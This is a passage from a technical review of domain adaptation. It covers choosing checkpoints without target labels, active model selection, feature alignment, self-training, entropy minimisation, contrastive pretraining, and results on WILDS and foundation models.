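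On seven of the brain and chest scenarios, two-level agreement chose checkpoints with an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single score, a modified version of DEV. The selection gap fell from 9.3 to 6.4 points, and two-level agreement beat every individual score in five of the seven scenarios. The 9.3-point gap is a fairer measure of what one score can do than the 6.4-point gap in the larger study, because it comes from using the same score in every scenario. In the larger study, using target labels to choose the best score for each of these seven scenarios left a gap of about seven points. Two-level agreement did slightly better without target labels, but the comparison is rough because one scenario used a different network.

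Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) also obtained good results from agreement in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. Their method, CODA, is mainly for choosing which inputs an expert should label, but it can select a model before any are labelled. It adds up all the candidates' predicted probabilities for an input and takes the top class as a pseudo-label. It then estimates each candidate's confusion matrix by combining these pseudo-labels with a cautious initial guess that the candidate is right half the time in every class. The table gives selection gaps for the twelve DomainNet tasks and for the camera traps and hospital slides from WILDS.

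| Selection gap without target labels (points) | DomainNet (average) | Camera traps | Hospital slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 2.4 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| DEV | 17.5 | | |
| Entropy | 4.4 | | |
| EnsV | 2.0 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| CODA before any labels | 1.1 | 6.1 | 11.3 |

Source validation did much better on DomainNet here than in Musgrave and colleagues' benchmark, probably because all 200 candidates for each task were adapted models, so it could not pick the unadapted one. Agreement was excellent on DomainNet. On camera traps, source validation had a gap of almost ten points, and EnsV reduced it to one. On hospital slides, however, both forms of agreement were much worse than source validation, which would be expected if many of the candidates made the same errors. Without target labels, a developer could not have told whether agreement would select well or badly.

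In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) rank six publicly available models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They sort the target images into groups by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia. For each group, they train two small classifiers, one with the whole group labelled healthy and the other with the whole group labelled sick, adding labelled source images of the opposite class each time. If everyone in the group is healthy, the first classifier works well on held-out source images and the second works badly. If the group is a mixture, the two do about equally well. A model gets a high score if each of its groups is mostly healthy or mostly sick.

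When Larrea and colleagues trained a small classification head on top of each model, the score had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the models' true performance on Spanish X-rays, whichever of three American datasets served as the source. This correlation is less informative than it looks because there were only six models. A value of 0.943 means that one pair of neighbouring models was swapped in the ranking, and 0.886 means two such swaps, so a single swap can separate a better result from a worse one. The three results are also not independent, because they share the same models and target domain. One of the six was a general-purpose model without medical training, which was easy to place last.

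Source validation did better than the label-free score in three of six comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. The unlabelled data helped more when labelled source data were scarce. With 50 held-out source images from the smallest dataset, the label-free score had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for source validation. However, Larrea and colleagues sampled the target images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source data. This requires target labels and removes the label shift that a hospital would face.

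### Scores that resemble the training objective

In the study of two-level agreement, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7% when Xiong and colleagues used each score to nominate checkpoints from all the algorithms together instead of from each one separately. They suggest that the checkpoints nominated from the combined pool are mostly models whose training objective resembles the score.

Low entropy on target inputs may be a sign that a model recognises what is in the images, if the model was not trained to minimise that entropy. An algorithm that does minimise it can succeed by putting every image into the same class, so low entropy mostly reflects how strongly the algorithm minimised it. Selecting checkpoints by low entropy then favours the ones that were trained hardest to reduce it. It also favours this algorithm over all others, even if they are more accurate.

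The clearest evidence comes from *test-time adaptation*, in which a model keeps adjusting to unlabelled inputs while in use. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) chose hyperparameters for seven such methods using several label-free scores. One method, TENT, minimises entropy. Another, AdaContrast, trains the model to treat altered copies of an image alike. This closely resembles a consistency score, which measures how little the predictions change when an image is blurred, cropped or recoloured. The table gives accuracies on artificially corrupted photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100-C) and 1,000 classes (ImageNet-C).

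| | No adaptation | Chosen by a score like the training objective | Chosen by a different score | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, 100 classes | 53.6% | 5.3% (entropy) | 59.6% (consistency) | 60.2% |
| TENT, 1,000 classes | 18.0% | 1.5% (entropy) | 29.8% (consistency) | 31.4% |
| AdaContrast, 100 classes | 53.6% | 38.0% (consistency) | 64.4% (neighbourhood density) | 64.4% |
| AdaContrast, 1,000 classes | 18.0% | 3.9% (consistency) | 31.8% (neighbourhood density) | 33.3% |

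Consistency works well as a selection score for TENT but very badly for AdaContrast, so the problem lies in the pairing of score and method. MEMO also minimises entropy, but it resets the model to its initial state after every image, so damage cannot build up. Selection by entropy gave it 61.0% on the 100-class data, close to the oracle's 61.3%.

Selecting settings with a score unlike the training objective worked for runs of ordinary length, but not always for longer ones. Neighbourhood density had matched the oracle for AdaContrast, but when Cygert and colleagues repeated the test data ten times, selecting by it gave an accuracy of 7.4% on drawings and other renditions of objects. Hyperparameters that had worked for TENT on a different dataset gave 28.7% on the 100-class data, compared with 60.4% for the best setting. Accuracy on source data was the only score without target labels that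 clearly separated working models from collapsed ones, though it seldom identified the best setting.

Ordinary adaptation can show the same effect. *Minimum class confusion* is a training objective that rewards clear-cut predictions, and researchers also use it as a score. In one of Xiong and colleagues' brain scenarios, the score picked a checkpoint with 76.2% accuracy from the models trained on that objective, although the best of them reached 89.9%. From models trained in other ways, it picked checkpoints with 81.9% to 87.9% accuracy. The nuclear norm, however, did about as well on models trained to maximise it as on the others, so a score's resemblance to the training objective is a warning sign but does not reliably predict failure.

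Selection scores can also mislead when they are computed on the same unlabelled images used for training. Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 target images pseudo-labels, 250 of them wrong, and trains until the model reproduces them all with high confidence. The model will then score very well on these images by both entropy and agreement with the pseudo-labels, despite the errors. It may be much less confident on 1,000 new target images, which would reveal that it had memorised its pseudo-labels. Ericsson and colleagues found that proper validation splits improved selection, and Lalou and colleagues likewise computed their scores on target inputs held out from training.

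Held-out unlabelled images can be used to detect that a model has memorised particular inputs. A model that has learned the wrong rule, such as putting everything into one class or sorting by colour, will be just as confident on new images, so detecting this failure requires a different kind of evidence.

### What a few target labels are worth

Cygert and colleagues found that 100 random target labels were usually enough to choose hyperparameters that scored within one point of the oracle. Even with only 8 to 16 settings to choose from, however, the loss was sometimes larger. It was 3.7 points for one method on the 1,000-class data.

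Labelling randomly chosen images is inefficient because all the good candidates classify most images alike. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of the images in a two-class task, and one of them is right on 70% of those, which makes it four points more accurate overall. Among 100 randomly chosen images, the models will disagree on about ten, and choosing the model that is right on more of these ten identifies the better one about 90% of the time. An expert who labels only ten images, all from the disagreements, gets the same result with a tenth of the work.

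*Active model selection* puts this idea into practice. CODA starts from the confusion matrices that it derived from the consensus, and repeats four steps:

1. From the matrices and their uncertainty, it calculates the probability that each candidate is the best. Call this distribution $P_{\text{best}}$.
2. For every unlabelled image $x$ and every class $c$, it calculates what the distribution would become if the label turned out to be $c$. Call this $P^{c}_{\text{best}}$.
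3. It asks an expert to label the image with the highest expected information gain,
$$\text{EIG}(x)=H(P_{\text{best}})-\sum_c \pi(c\mid x)\,H(P^{c}_{\text{best}}),$$
where $H$ is the entropy and $\pi(c\mid x)$ is the current estimate of the probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$.
4. It updates the confusion matrices with the expert's answer.

The method uses the unlabelled data to make an initial guess about which candidates are good and to identify where a label would make a difference. Kay and colleagues tested it on 26 tasks, each with 9 to 240 candidates. It found a model within one point of the best after fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and after fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

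| Selection gap with target labels (points) | DomainNet (average) | Camera traps | Hospital slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random labels | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 random labels | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 50 labels chosen by CODA | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 labels chosen by CODA | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

On DomainNet, CODA had a gap of 1.1 points before it used any labels, so the candidates' consensus on several thousand unlabelled images was about as useful as 100 random labels. On the hospital slides, selecting by agreement on 85,054 unlabelled patches left a gap of more than eleven points, and 50 random labels reduced it to half a point. Labels are therefore not always much better than a good label-free score, but they reduced the gap in the cases where agreement failed.

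Letting a consensus choose the labels can also go wrong. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, CODA's gap rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels to 56 points after 100, because it had switched to a model that gave every sentence the same answer. Random labelling had a gap of 2.9 points after 100 labels. Kay and colleagues attribute the failure to unequal class frequencies and biased candidates together. CODA overestimated how balanced the classes were, so it misjudged the models that favour one class. It also did badly on a toxic-comment detection task, where the best model was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one.

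When an algorithm chooses which images to label, those labels also give a poor estimate of accuracy, because they come mostly from images on which the candidate models disagree. A hospital that wants to know how often its chosen model will be wrong needs a separate random sample. With 100 labelled patients in that sample, the standard error of the estimated error rate is at most five percentage points.

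## Training on unlabelled data from the target domain

Unlabelled target inputs can be used in training, as the set $U$ in the penalty $R(\theta;\,U)$, as well as for choosing among checkpoints. *Feature alignment* makes a network's features similar in the two domains, *self-training* uses the model's own predictions as labels, and *self-supervised pretraining* learns features from unlabelled inputs before any labels are used. All three methods rely on assumptions about the missing labels and can produce a worse model than standard training.

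### Feature alignment

Let $\phi(x)$ be a network's features and $g$ its final part, which predicts the class from them. If a tumour patch from a new hospital has the same features as one from a source hospital, $g$ will classify both in the same way. Without target labels, alignment methods cannot match the patches class by class, so they match the overall distributions of source and target features.

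Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, do this with a second classifier $c$, which predicts from the features whether an input came from the source or the target. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has the objective

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\;\max_{c}\;\; L_{\text{source}}(g\circ\phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(c\circ\phi),$$

where $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the loss of the domain classifier on inputs from both domains. A training step works as follows:

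1. The network computes features for some labelled source images and some unlabelled target images.
2. $g$ predicts the class of the source images, and $c$ predicts the domain of all the images.
3. The parameters of $g$ and $c$ change so as to lower their own losses.
4. The parameters of $\phi$ change so as to lower the class loss and *raise* the domain loss.

Ganin and colleagues fit this into ordinary training with a *gradient reversal layer* between $\phi$ and $c$. The layer passes the features through unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient coming back from $c$. In a small test, the source data were 300 points in two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and the target data were similar points rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified every point in both domains correctly.

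Correlation alignment (CORAL) needs no second classifier. It penalises the difference between the feature covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ of the two domains,

$$R=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The version that Sagawa and colleagues tested also compares the means.

### The term that needs target labels

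Ganin and colleagues justify alignment with a bound that Shai Ben-David and others had proved some years earlier. As before, $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ are the shares of source and target inputs on which two classifiers disagree. Apart from sampling error, every classifier $h$ in a given family satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+D+\beta,$$

$$D=\max_{h,h'}\big|\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h')\big|,\qquad \beta=\min_{h'}\big[\epsilon_S(h')+\epsilon_T(h')\big].$$

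The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error $\beta$. If $h$ is wrong on an input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h,h^*)\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_S(h,h^*)+D\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_S(h^*)+\epsilon_S(h)+D.$$

Labelled source data are enough to estimate $\epsilon_S(h)$, and unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate $D$. If no classifier can use the features to tell the domains apart, $D$ is close to zero. DANN therefore lowers the first two terms, $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $D$. The third term, $\beta$, contains the target error of $h^*$, so *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls it intractable.

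It isn't safe to treat $\beta$ as a small constant and ignore it, because $h$ works on the features and so $\beta$ changes whenever $\phi$ does. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5, otherwise 0" is right in both domains, so $\beta=0$. Now let $\phi$ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 and no classifier can tell them apart, but the source labels are 1 in the upper half and the target labels are 1 in the lower half. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets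 every target input wrong, and any classifier's source and target error rates sum to 1, so $\beta=1$.

The circles and squares show the same problem in a milder form if shape determines the label.

| Features record | Lowest error of a domain classifier | Source error | Target error | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Shape only | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 25% | 0 | 0 or 50% | 0 |

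DANN penalises features that record both colour and shape, because the domain classifier can then identify blue circles and red squares as target data. Features that record only colour have the same objective value as features that record only shape, so DANN may well discard the shape.

### Unequal class frequencies

Alignment fails for a simpler reason if the proportions of the classes differ between the two domains. Suppose 1,000 source images show 500 cats and 500 dogs, and 1,000 target images show 100 cats and 900 dogs. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model predicts "cat" equally often in both. A model that classifies every source image correctly therefore predicts "cat" for 500 target images. Only 100 target images show cats, so at least 400 of those predictions are wrong.

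Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove this in general. If a share $\rho_S$ of the source and a share $\rho_T$ of the target belong to one of two classes, perfect alignment with zero source error implies

$$\epsilon_T\ge|\rho_S-\rho_T|,$$

which is 40% here. Allowing some source errors doesn't help much, because the two error rates must still add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for features that are only partly aligned, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

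Zhao and colleagues observed this effect when they trained DANN on four transfers between three digit datasets, in which some digits are more common than others. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of this decline, but finding the peak without target labels is the same problem as selecting a model without them.

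Wu and colleagues propose penalising features only where they are much more common in the target than in the source. In the cats and dogs example, a perfect classifier becomes possible once the penalty tolerates a ratio of $0.9/0.5=1.8$. Developers would have to choose the tolerance without knowing the target frequencies, and a higher tolerance weakens the guarantee if the model makes errors on the source. The change also doesn't ensure that target dogs end up with the features of source dogs. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how any domain-adversarial method could guarantee this.

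### Self-training

Self-training treats the model's predictions on target inputs as labels and continues training on them. This can correct errors even though the pseudo-labels contain nothing that the model did not already predict, because a network that learns from many similar images tends to give them all the same label, and the majority label may be right.

Suppose a group of similar target images all belong to one of two classes, and a share $q$ of them have the correct pseudo-label. In each round, every image takes the most common label among three randomly chosen images from its group. The new share of correct labels is

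$$q'=q^3+3q^2(1-q)=3q^2-2q^3.$$

| Correct at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 10.1% | 0.2% |

The labels in a group all end up correct if most of them were correct at the start, and all end up wrong if most were wrong. The average starting accuracy therefore does not determine the final accuracy. Three equally large groups with 80%, 60% and 40% correct labels average 60% at the start and end up at about 67%. Three equally large groups with 90%, 45% and 45% also average 60%, but end up at 33%.

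In this model, errors are scattered at random within a group. A spurious feature makes them systematic. If a network sorts by colour, every blue circle gets the wrong pseudo-label, so training has no correct majority to spread. Keeping only confident predictions raises the share of correct pseudo-labels if those predictions are more accurate than the rest, but they aren't when the network sorts by colour with high confidence.

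According to *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones et al., 2022), some analyses of adaptation assume that the source model is already reasonably accurate in the target domain and that the target data satisfy an "expansion" condition, which roughly means that correct labels can spread from each part of a class to its neighbours. Others assume that the shift happens gradually. Suppose a network classifies animals by one feature, which lies between −2 and 2 for cats and between 8 and 12 for dogs, and places its threshold at 5. As the camera ages, all values rise by 2 each month. After one month the old threshold still separates the classes, and retraining on the pseudo-labels moves it to 7. Repeating this each month keeps every prediction correct. After four months without adaptation, however, the cats lie between 6 and 10, above the old threshold, so the network labels every cat "dog" and retraining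 preserves the mistake.

Three self-training methods differ mainly in when they produce the labels. *Pseudo-Label*, from 2013, relabels the images in every batch with the current model. *FixMatch* does so too, but predicts the label from a slightly altered copy $a(x)$ of an image, such as a shifted one, and trains on a heavily altered copy $A(x)$, perhaps with changed colours and a missing patch:

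$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1\{\max_k p_k(a(x_i))\ge\tau\}\;\ell\big(f(A(x_i)),\,\hat y_i\big),\qquad \hat y_i=\arg\max_k p_k(a(x_i)).$$

The threshold $\tau$ leaves out uncertain images. *Noisy Student* takes pseudo-labels only from networks that have finished training. It first trains a teacher on the labelled source data, and the teacher labels the target images. A student then trains on heavily altered images from both sets and becomes the next teacher.

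### Entropy minimisation

A developer can also train the model to lower the entropy of its predictions on target inputs, without assigning labels to them. The usual justification is the *cluster assumption*, that the boundary between two classes runs through regions with few inputs. A model that is unsure about many inputs has its boundary in a region with many inputs, and lowering the entropy moves the boundary out of that region.

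With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between the two logits and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the first class. If the model could adjust $z$ separately for each input, a step of size $\mu$ to lower the entropy would replace $z$ by

$$z+\mu\,z\,p(1-p).$$

The added term has the same sign as $z$, so it moves a prediction of 60% "dog" towards 100%. As with pseudo-labels, the prediction can switch to "cat" only because training on other inputs changes the same parameters.

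Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Adaptation*, first published in 2020, point out that entropy is unreliable if the model is not locally smooth. A very flexible network can be certain about every image while its boundary winds between near neighbours. They therefore add the penalty

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\xi}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big),$$

where KL measures the difference between two predictions. The penalty is large if some small change $r$ to the image would alter the prediction. Their method also keeps the parameters close to those of the source model. It uses no source data during adaptation, which suits a hospital that may receive a trained model but not the patients' images behind it.

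Test-time adaptation often minimises entropy alone, which can cause the collapse described for TENT in the preceding section. Recent work on CLIP shows how the collapse starts. In *Uniformity First* (2025), an unadapted CLIP model assigned about 20% of the photographs with artificial noise to a single one of 1,000 equally common classes, although no more than 0.1% belonged there. Training on entropy alone made the imbalance worse. *CAMA* (2026) traces the bias to image corruption, which compresses the images' features, and proves that entropy minimisation then amplifies this bias until the predictions collapse. It proposes an objective that lowers entropy while discouraging the model from assigning every image to the same class. This prevented collapse wherever plain entropy minimisation had caused it, and beat earlier methods in all but one combination of model and benchmark.

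### Pretraining on target inputs

*Contrastive pretraining* uses no class labels or pseudo-labels. It takes two altered copies of the same image and trains the network to give them similar features, while giving different images different features. Shen and colleagues pretrained on unlabelled source and target images together and then fine-tuned the network on labelled source images. The objective they analyse is

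$$\min_\phi\;-2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x'))^2\big],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are copies of one image and $x'$ is a copy of an unrelated one.

Their example has labelled sketches of clocks and butterflies as the source, and unlabelled photographs of the same things as the target. Alterations can blur the difference between images. A photograph without its colours resembles a sketch, and a crop that keeps 8% of an image may show only a few lines that could belong to either object. Suppose the relative frequency with which alterations connect two images is

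- $\rho=10$ if they have the same class and the same domain,
- $\alpha=4$ if only the domain differs,
- $\beta=3$ if only the class differs, and
- $\gamma=1$ if both differ.

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the term in Ben-David's bound.) Apart from a constant, there are three possible features, and pretraining keeps the strongest ones.

| | Domain feature | Class feature | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
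| Clock sketch | + | + | + |
| Butterfly sketch | + | − | − |
| Clock photograph | − | + | − |
| Butterfly photograph | − | − | + |
| Strength | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma=8$ | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma=10$ | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta=4$ |

On the sketches, the class feature and the mixed feature are identical, so both fit the labelled source data equally well. On the photographs they are opposite, so a classifier that used the mixed feature would get every photograph wrong. If the network has room for only two of the three features, pretraining drops the mixed feature, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$. Fine-tuning on the sketches then produces a classifier that gets every photograph right. Pretraining keeps the domain feature, so the two domains are still easy to tell apart, but the classifier does not use that feature.

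If we exchange the values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the class feature has a strength of 4 and the mixed feature 10. Pretraining then keeps the mixed feature, and target accuracy falls to zero. Choosing the alterations therefore means making an assumption about the missing labels. Recolouring the circles and squares connects red circles to blue circles and favours a shape rule. If the task were to sort by colour, the same alterations would favour the wrong rule.

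Shen and colleagues compared this approach with DANN and with SENTRY, a self-training method. The table shows each method's accuracy on the target domain. Pretraining had only one set of alterations. Every other method was tested with two, and the table shows the better result.

| | Standard training | DANN | SENTRY | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 40 classes (12 transfers) | 37.7% | 45.8% | 31.6% | 44.9% |
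| Living-17 (new kinds of the same classes) | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 (new kinds of the same classes) | 52.7% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 75.4% |

Pretraining was the best method or within a point of the best on all four, without aligning the domains. On DomainNet, a classifier identified the domain from the pretrained features with 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN's features. Distinguishing two domains was about as easy as distinguishing two classes.

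The researchers also tested whether connections between the domains were responsible. They estimated $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for the twelve DomainNet transfers from how often a classifier confused altered images. A formula with the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ accounted for 78% of the variation in how far target accuracy exceeded that of the worst source for the same target, though a close fit is easier to get with two parameters and only twelve points. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on Living-17, where pretraining only on the images whose domain was most obvious, which do least to connect the domains, gave target accuracies 4 to 16 points lower than pretraining on the same number of random images.

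### The WILDS 2.0 experiments

Most of these successes came from standard benchmarks, such as collections of photographs and sketches. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues tested seven methods on the eight WILDS 2.0 datasets, in more than 600 runs. They used unlabelled data from the target domain where it existed, and from other domains for the camera traps and online comments. The table gives results in the test domains. Pretraining used SwAV, a contrastive method, for images, and involved predicting hidden words for text. The last column shows results for standard training with the true labels of the "unlabelled" data, where these were available.

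| | Standard training | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital slides (accuracy) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | |
| Satellite images, land use (accuracy in the worst region) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Camera traps (F1 score averaged over species) | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
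| Satellite images, wealth (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | |
| Wheat heads in field photographs (accuracy) | 50.5 | | | 42.7 | | 49.3 | | |
| Molecules (average precision) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | | 27.5 | | |
| Toxic comments (accuracy for the worst group) | 66.6 | | | 66.9 | | | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Product reviews (accuracy for the 10th-percentile user) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | | | 53.9 | 56.4 |

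Five of the 35 results with unlabelled data are higher than standard training, one of them by only 0.3 points. The other four come from Noisy Student and SwAV, each on both the hospital slides and the land-use images. Faulty code is unlikely to explain the other 30 results, because Sagawa and colleagues also tested methods on a DomainNet transfer from photographs to sketches, and all of those except CORAL beat standard training there.

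These results also benefited from labelled data that a developer may not have. Sagawa and colleagues used labelled data from another shifted domain, such as the fourth hospital, to tune the hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. This reveals no target labels, but it guides those choices better than source validation does.

On the hospital slides, SwAV raised accuracy by 9.4 points and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 2.0 points. Altering the images had already brought a larger gain without any unlabelled data, raising the accuracy of standard training from 70.8% to 82.0%. This is probably because random colour changes imitate the differences between hospitals' stains.

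Unequal class frequencies may explain part of DANN's failure on the same slides, because tumour is rarer in the unlabelled target patches than in the labelled ones. Suppose that half of the labelled source patches and 5% of the unlabelled target patches contain tumour. A model with perfectly aligned features and no errors on the source patches would classify half of the unlabelled patches as tumour, including at least 45 of every 95 normal ones. Its accuracy could not exceed about 76% on the test patches, half of which are normal. DANN reached 68.4%, though the comparison is rough because real alignment is never perfect. Class frequencies cannot explain why Noisy Student did so much better than FixMatch. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch's constantly changing pseudo-labels may have hurt its performance.

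On the camera-trap images, all the unlabelled data came from cameras outside the target domain, and no method improved on standard training. Training on the true labels of those images raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0, so the images were relevant to the target cameras, but the methods could not make up for the missing labels. On the land-use images, where the unlabelled data did come from the target domain, Noisy Student raised the score by three points, while training on the true labels raised it by almost 24.

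Several methods rely on data augmentation, which was harder to apply outside image classification. Cropping a field photograph can remove the wheat heads the model is meant to detect, and augmentation techniques for molecules and text were poorly developed. Further pretraining on comments and reviews may have failed because the language model's original training data already included similar text.

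### Foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Sagawa and colleagues mostly started from smaller networks, which for the photograph datasets were pretrained on ImageNet. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) revisits two of the WILDS datasets with DINOv3, Meta's foundation model trained on well over a billion unlabelled images.

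| Starting from DINOv3 | Unlabelled target images | Camera traps | Satellite images, land use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on source labels | no | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| DANN | yes | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| CORAL | yes | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Group DRO | no | 26.1 | 46.4 |
| Frozen network with a small classifier | no | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Further self-supervised training on source images | no | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| The same with metadata (FINO) | no | 52.9 | 53.3 |

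The starting model mattered far more than the adaptation method. On the camera traps, a small classifier on top of the unchanged network scored 51.4. In 2021, standard training had scored only 44.0, even with true labels for 819,120 additional images. Fine-tuning the whole network on source labels lowered the score, and DANN and CORAL lowered it further, although this time their unlabelled images came from the target cameras. Using images from the wrong cameras therefore does not fully explain why they failed in 2021. CORAL was also very sensitive to its weight $\lambda$, and its score fell from 38.5 to 24.6 when Gardès and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1.

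On the satellite images, DANN and CORAL beat fine-tuning by more than five points, which they had not done in 2021. Group DRO did just as well without any target images, by giving more weight to the years with the highest loss in the labelled data. FINO did best. It continues self-supervised training on source images and uses facts recorded with each image, such as place and date. For the satellite images, it trains the features to reflect the subregion and uses gradient reversal to remove information about the year. With FINO, people decide what the network should ignore, whereas DANN removes whatever distinguishes the two domains.

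Pretraining on unlabelled *target* images had worked best on the hospital slides, but none of these runs did this, and Gardès and colleagues did not test those slides. How well the frozen network performs also depends on how close the task is to its pretraining data, and Gardès and colleagues consider camera-trap photographs unusually close to DINOv3's. SigLIP2, trained on captioned images, scored 11.3 on the camera traps when frozen. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports that the shift between hospitals persists even with strong pretrained features. In its experiment, the loss on held-out source slides kept falling until the eighth pass through the data, by which time the network had overfitted to features specific to the source hospitals.

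To show that adaptation helps, an adapted model has to be compared with the same model before adaptation. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) warns that a newer model can score higher even if adaptation has not improved. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) makes the before-and-after comparison on the camera traps. CLIP scored 35.2 after fine-tuning on the source cameras, and 39.2 after it was then adjusted to each new camera with a few of that camera's images. The gain is real, but CLIP still scores far below the frozen DINOv3.

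Unlabelled target data can add much more when the labelled data are a poor substitute for target data. In *Domain Adaptation Based Pipeline for Character Classification and Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026), the labelled data were handwritten characters from a public collection and artificially generated characters. Adapting the model with unlabelled target images raised its F1 score, averaged over the characters, by 24 points, to slightly below the score of a model trained on target labels.

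Foundation models have also become a source of better pseudo-labels. According to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), self-training and entropy minimisation are still among the main strategies for CLIP-like models, alongside the use of outside resources. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) takes a model trained to classify every pixel in computer-generated street scenes and adapts it to photographs of real streets. It uses SAM, a model that separates objects from their surroundings, to correct the outlines of pseudo-labelled objects, and DINOv3 to compute a typical feature for each class. In two tests, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points higher than with strong adaptation methods. An outside model can correct errors that self-training would repeat, but it can also introduce its own.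 Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* that relying on a single foundation model biases adaptation towards what that model covers, so they use CLIP and BLIP together.

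## Training models to disagree on unlabelled data

Self-training and entropy minimisation strengthen the predictions of a single model, which doesn't help if that model sorts figures by colour. *Diversification* methods train two or more models that all fit the source labels, and use unlabelled inputs to make their predictions differ. If one model uses colour, a second model that fits the same labels but disagrees with it on blue circles must use something else, such as shape. Training can't identify which of the two models is right, but it does provide a good one to choose.

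### Worst-case disagreement

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, for diversity-by-disagreement training. They derive it by asking how wrong a trained model could be in the target domain. Let $h_1$ be a model from standard training, $y^*$ the correct rule and $\mathcal H$ the set of all models that fit the source labels. As before, $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ is the share of target inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree. If $y^*$ belongs to $\mathcal H$, which means that a single rule is right in both domains, then

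$$\epsilon_T(h_1,y^*)\;\le\;\max_{h_2\in\mathcal H}\,\epsilon_T(h_1,h_2).$$

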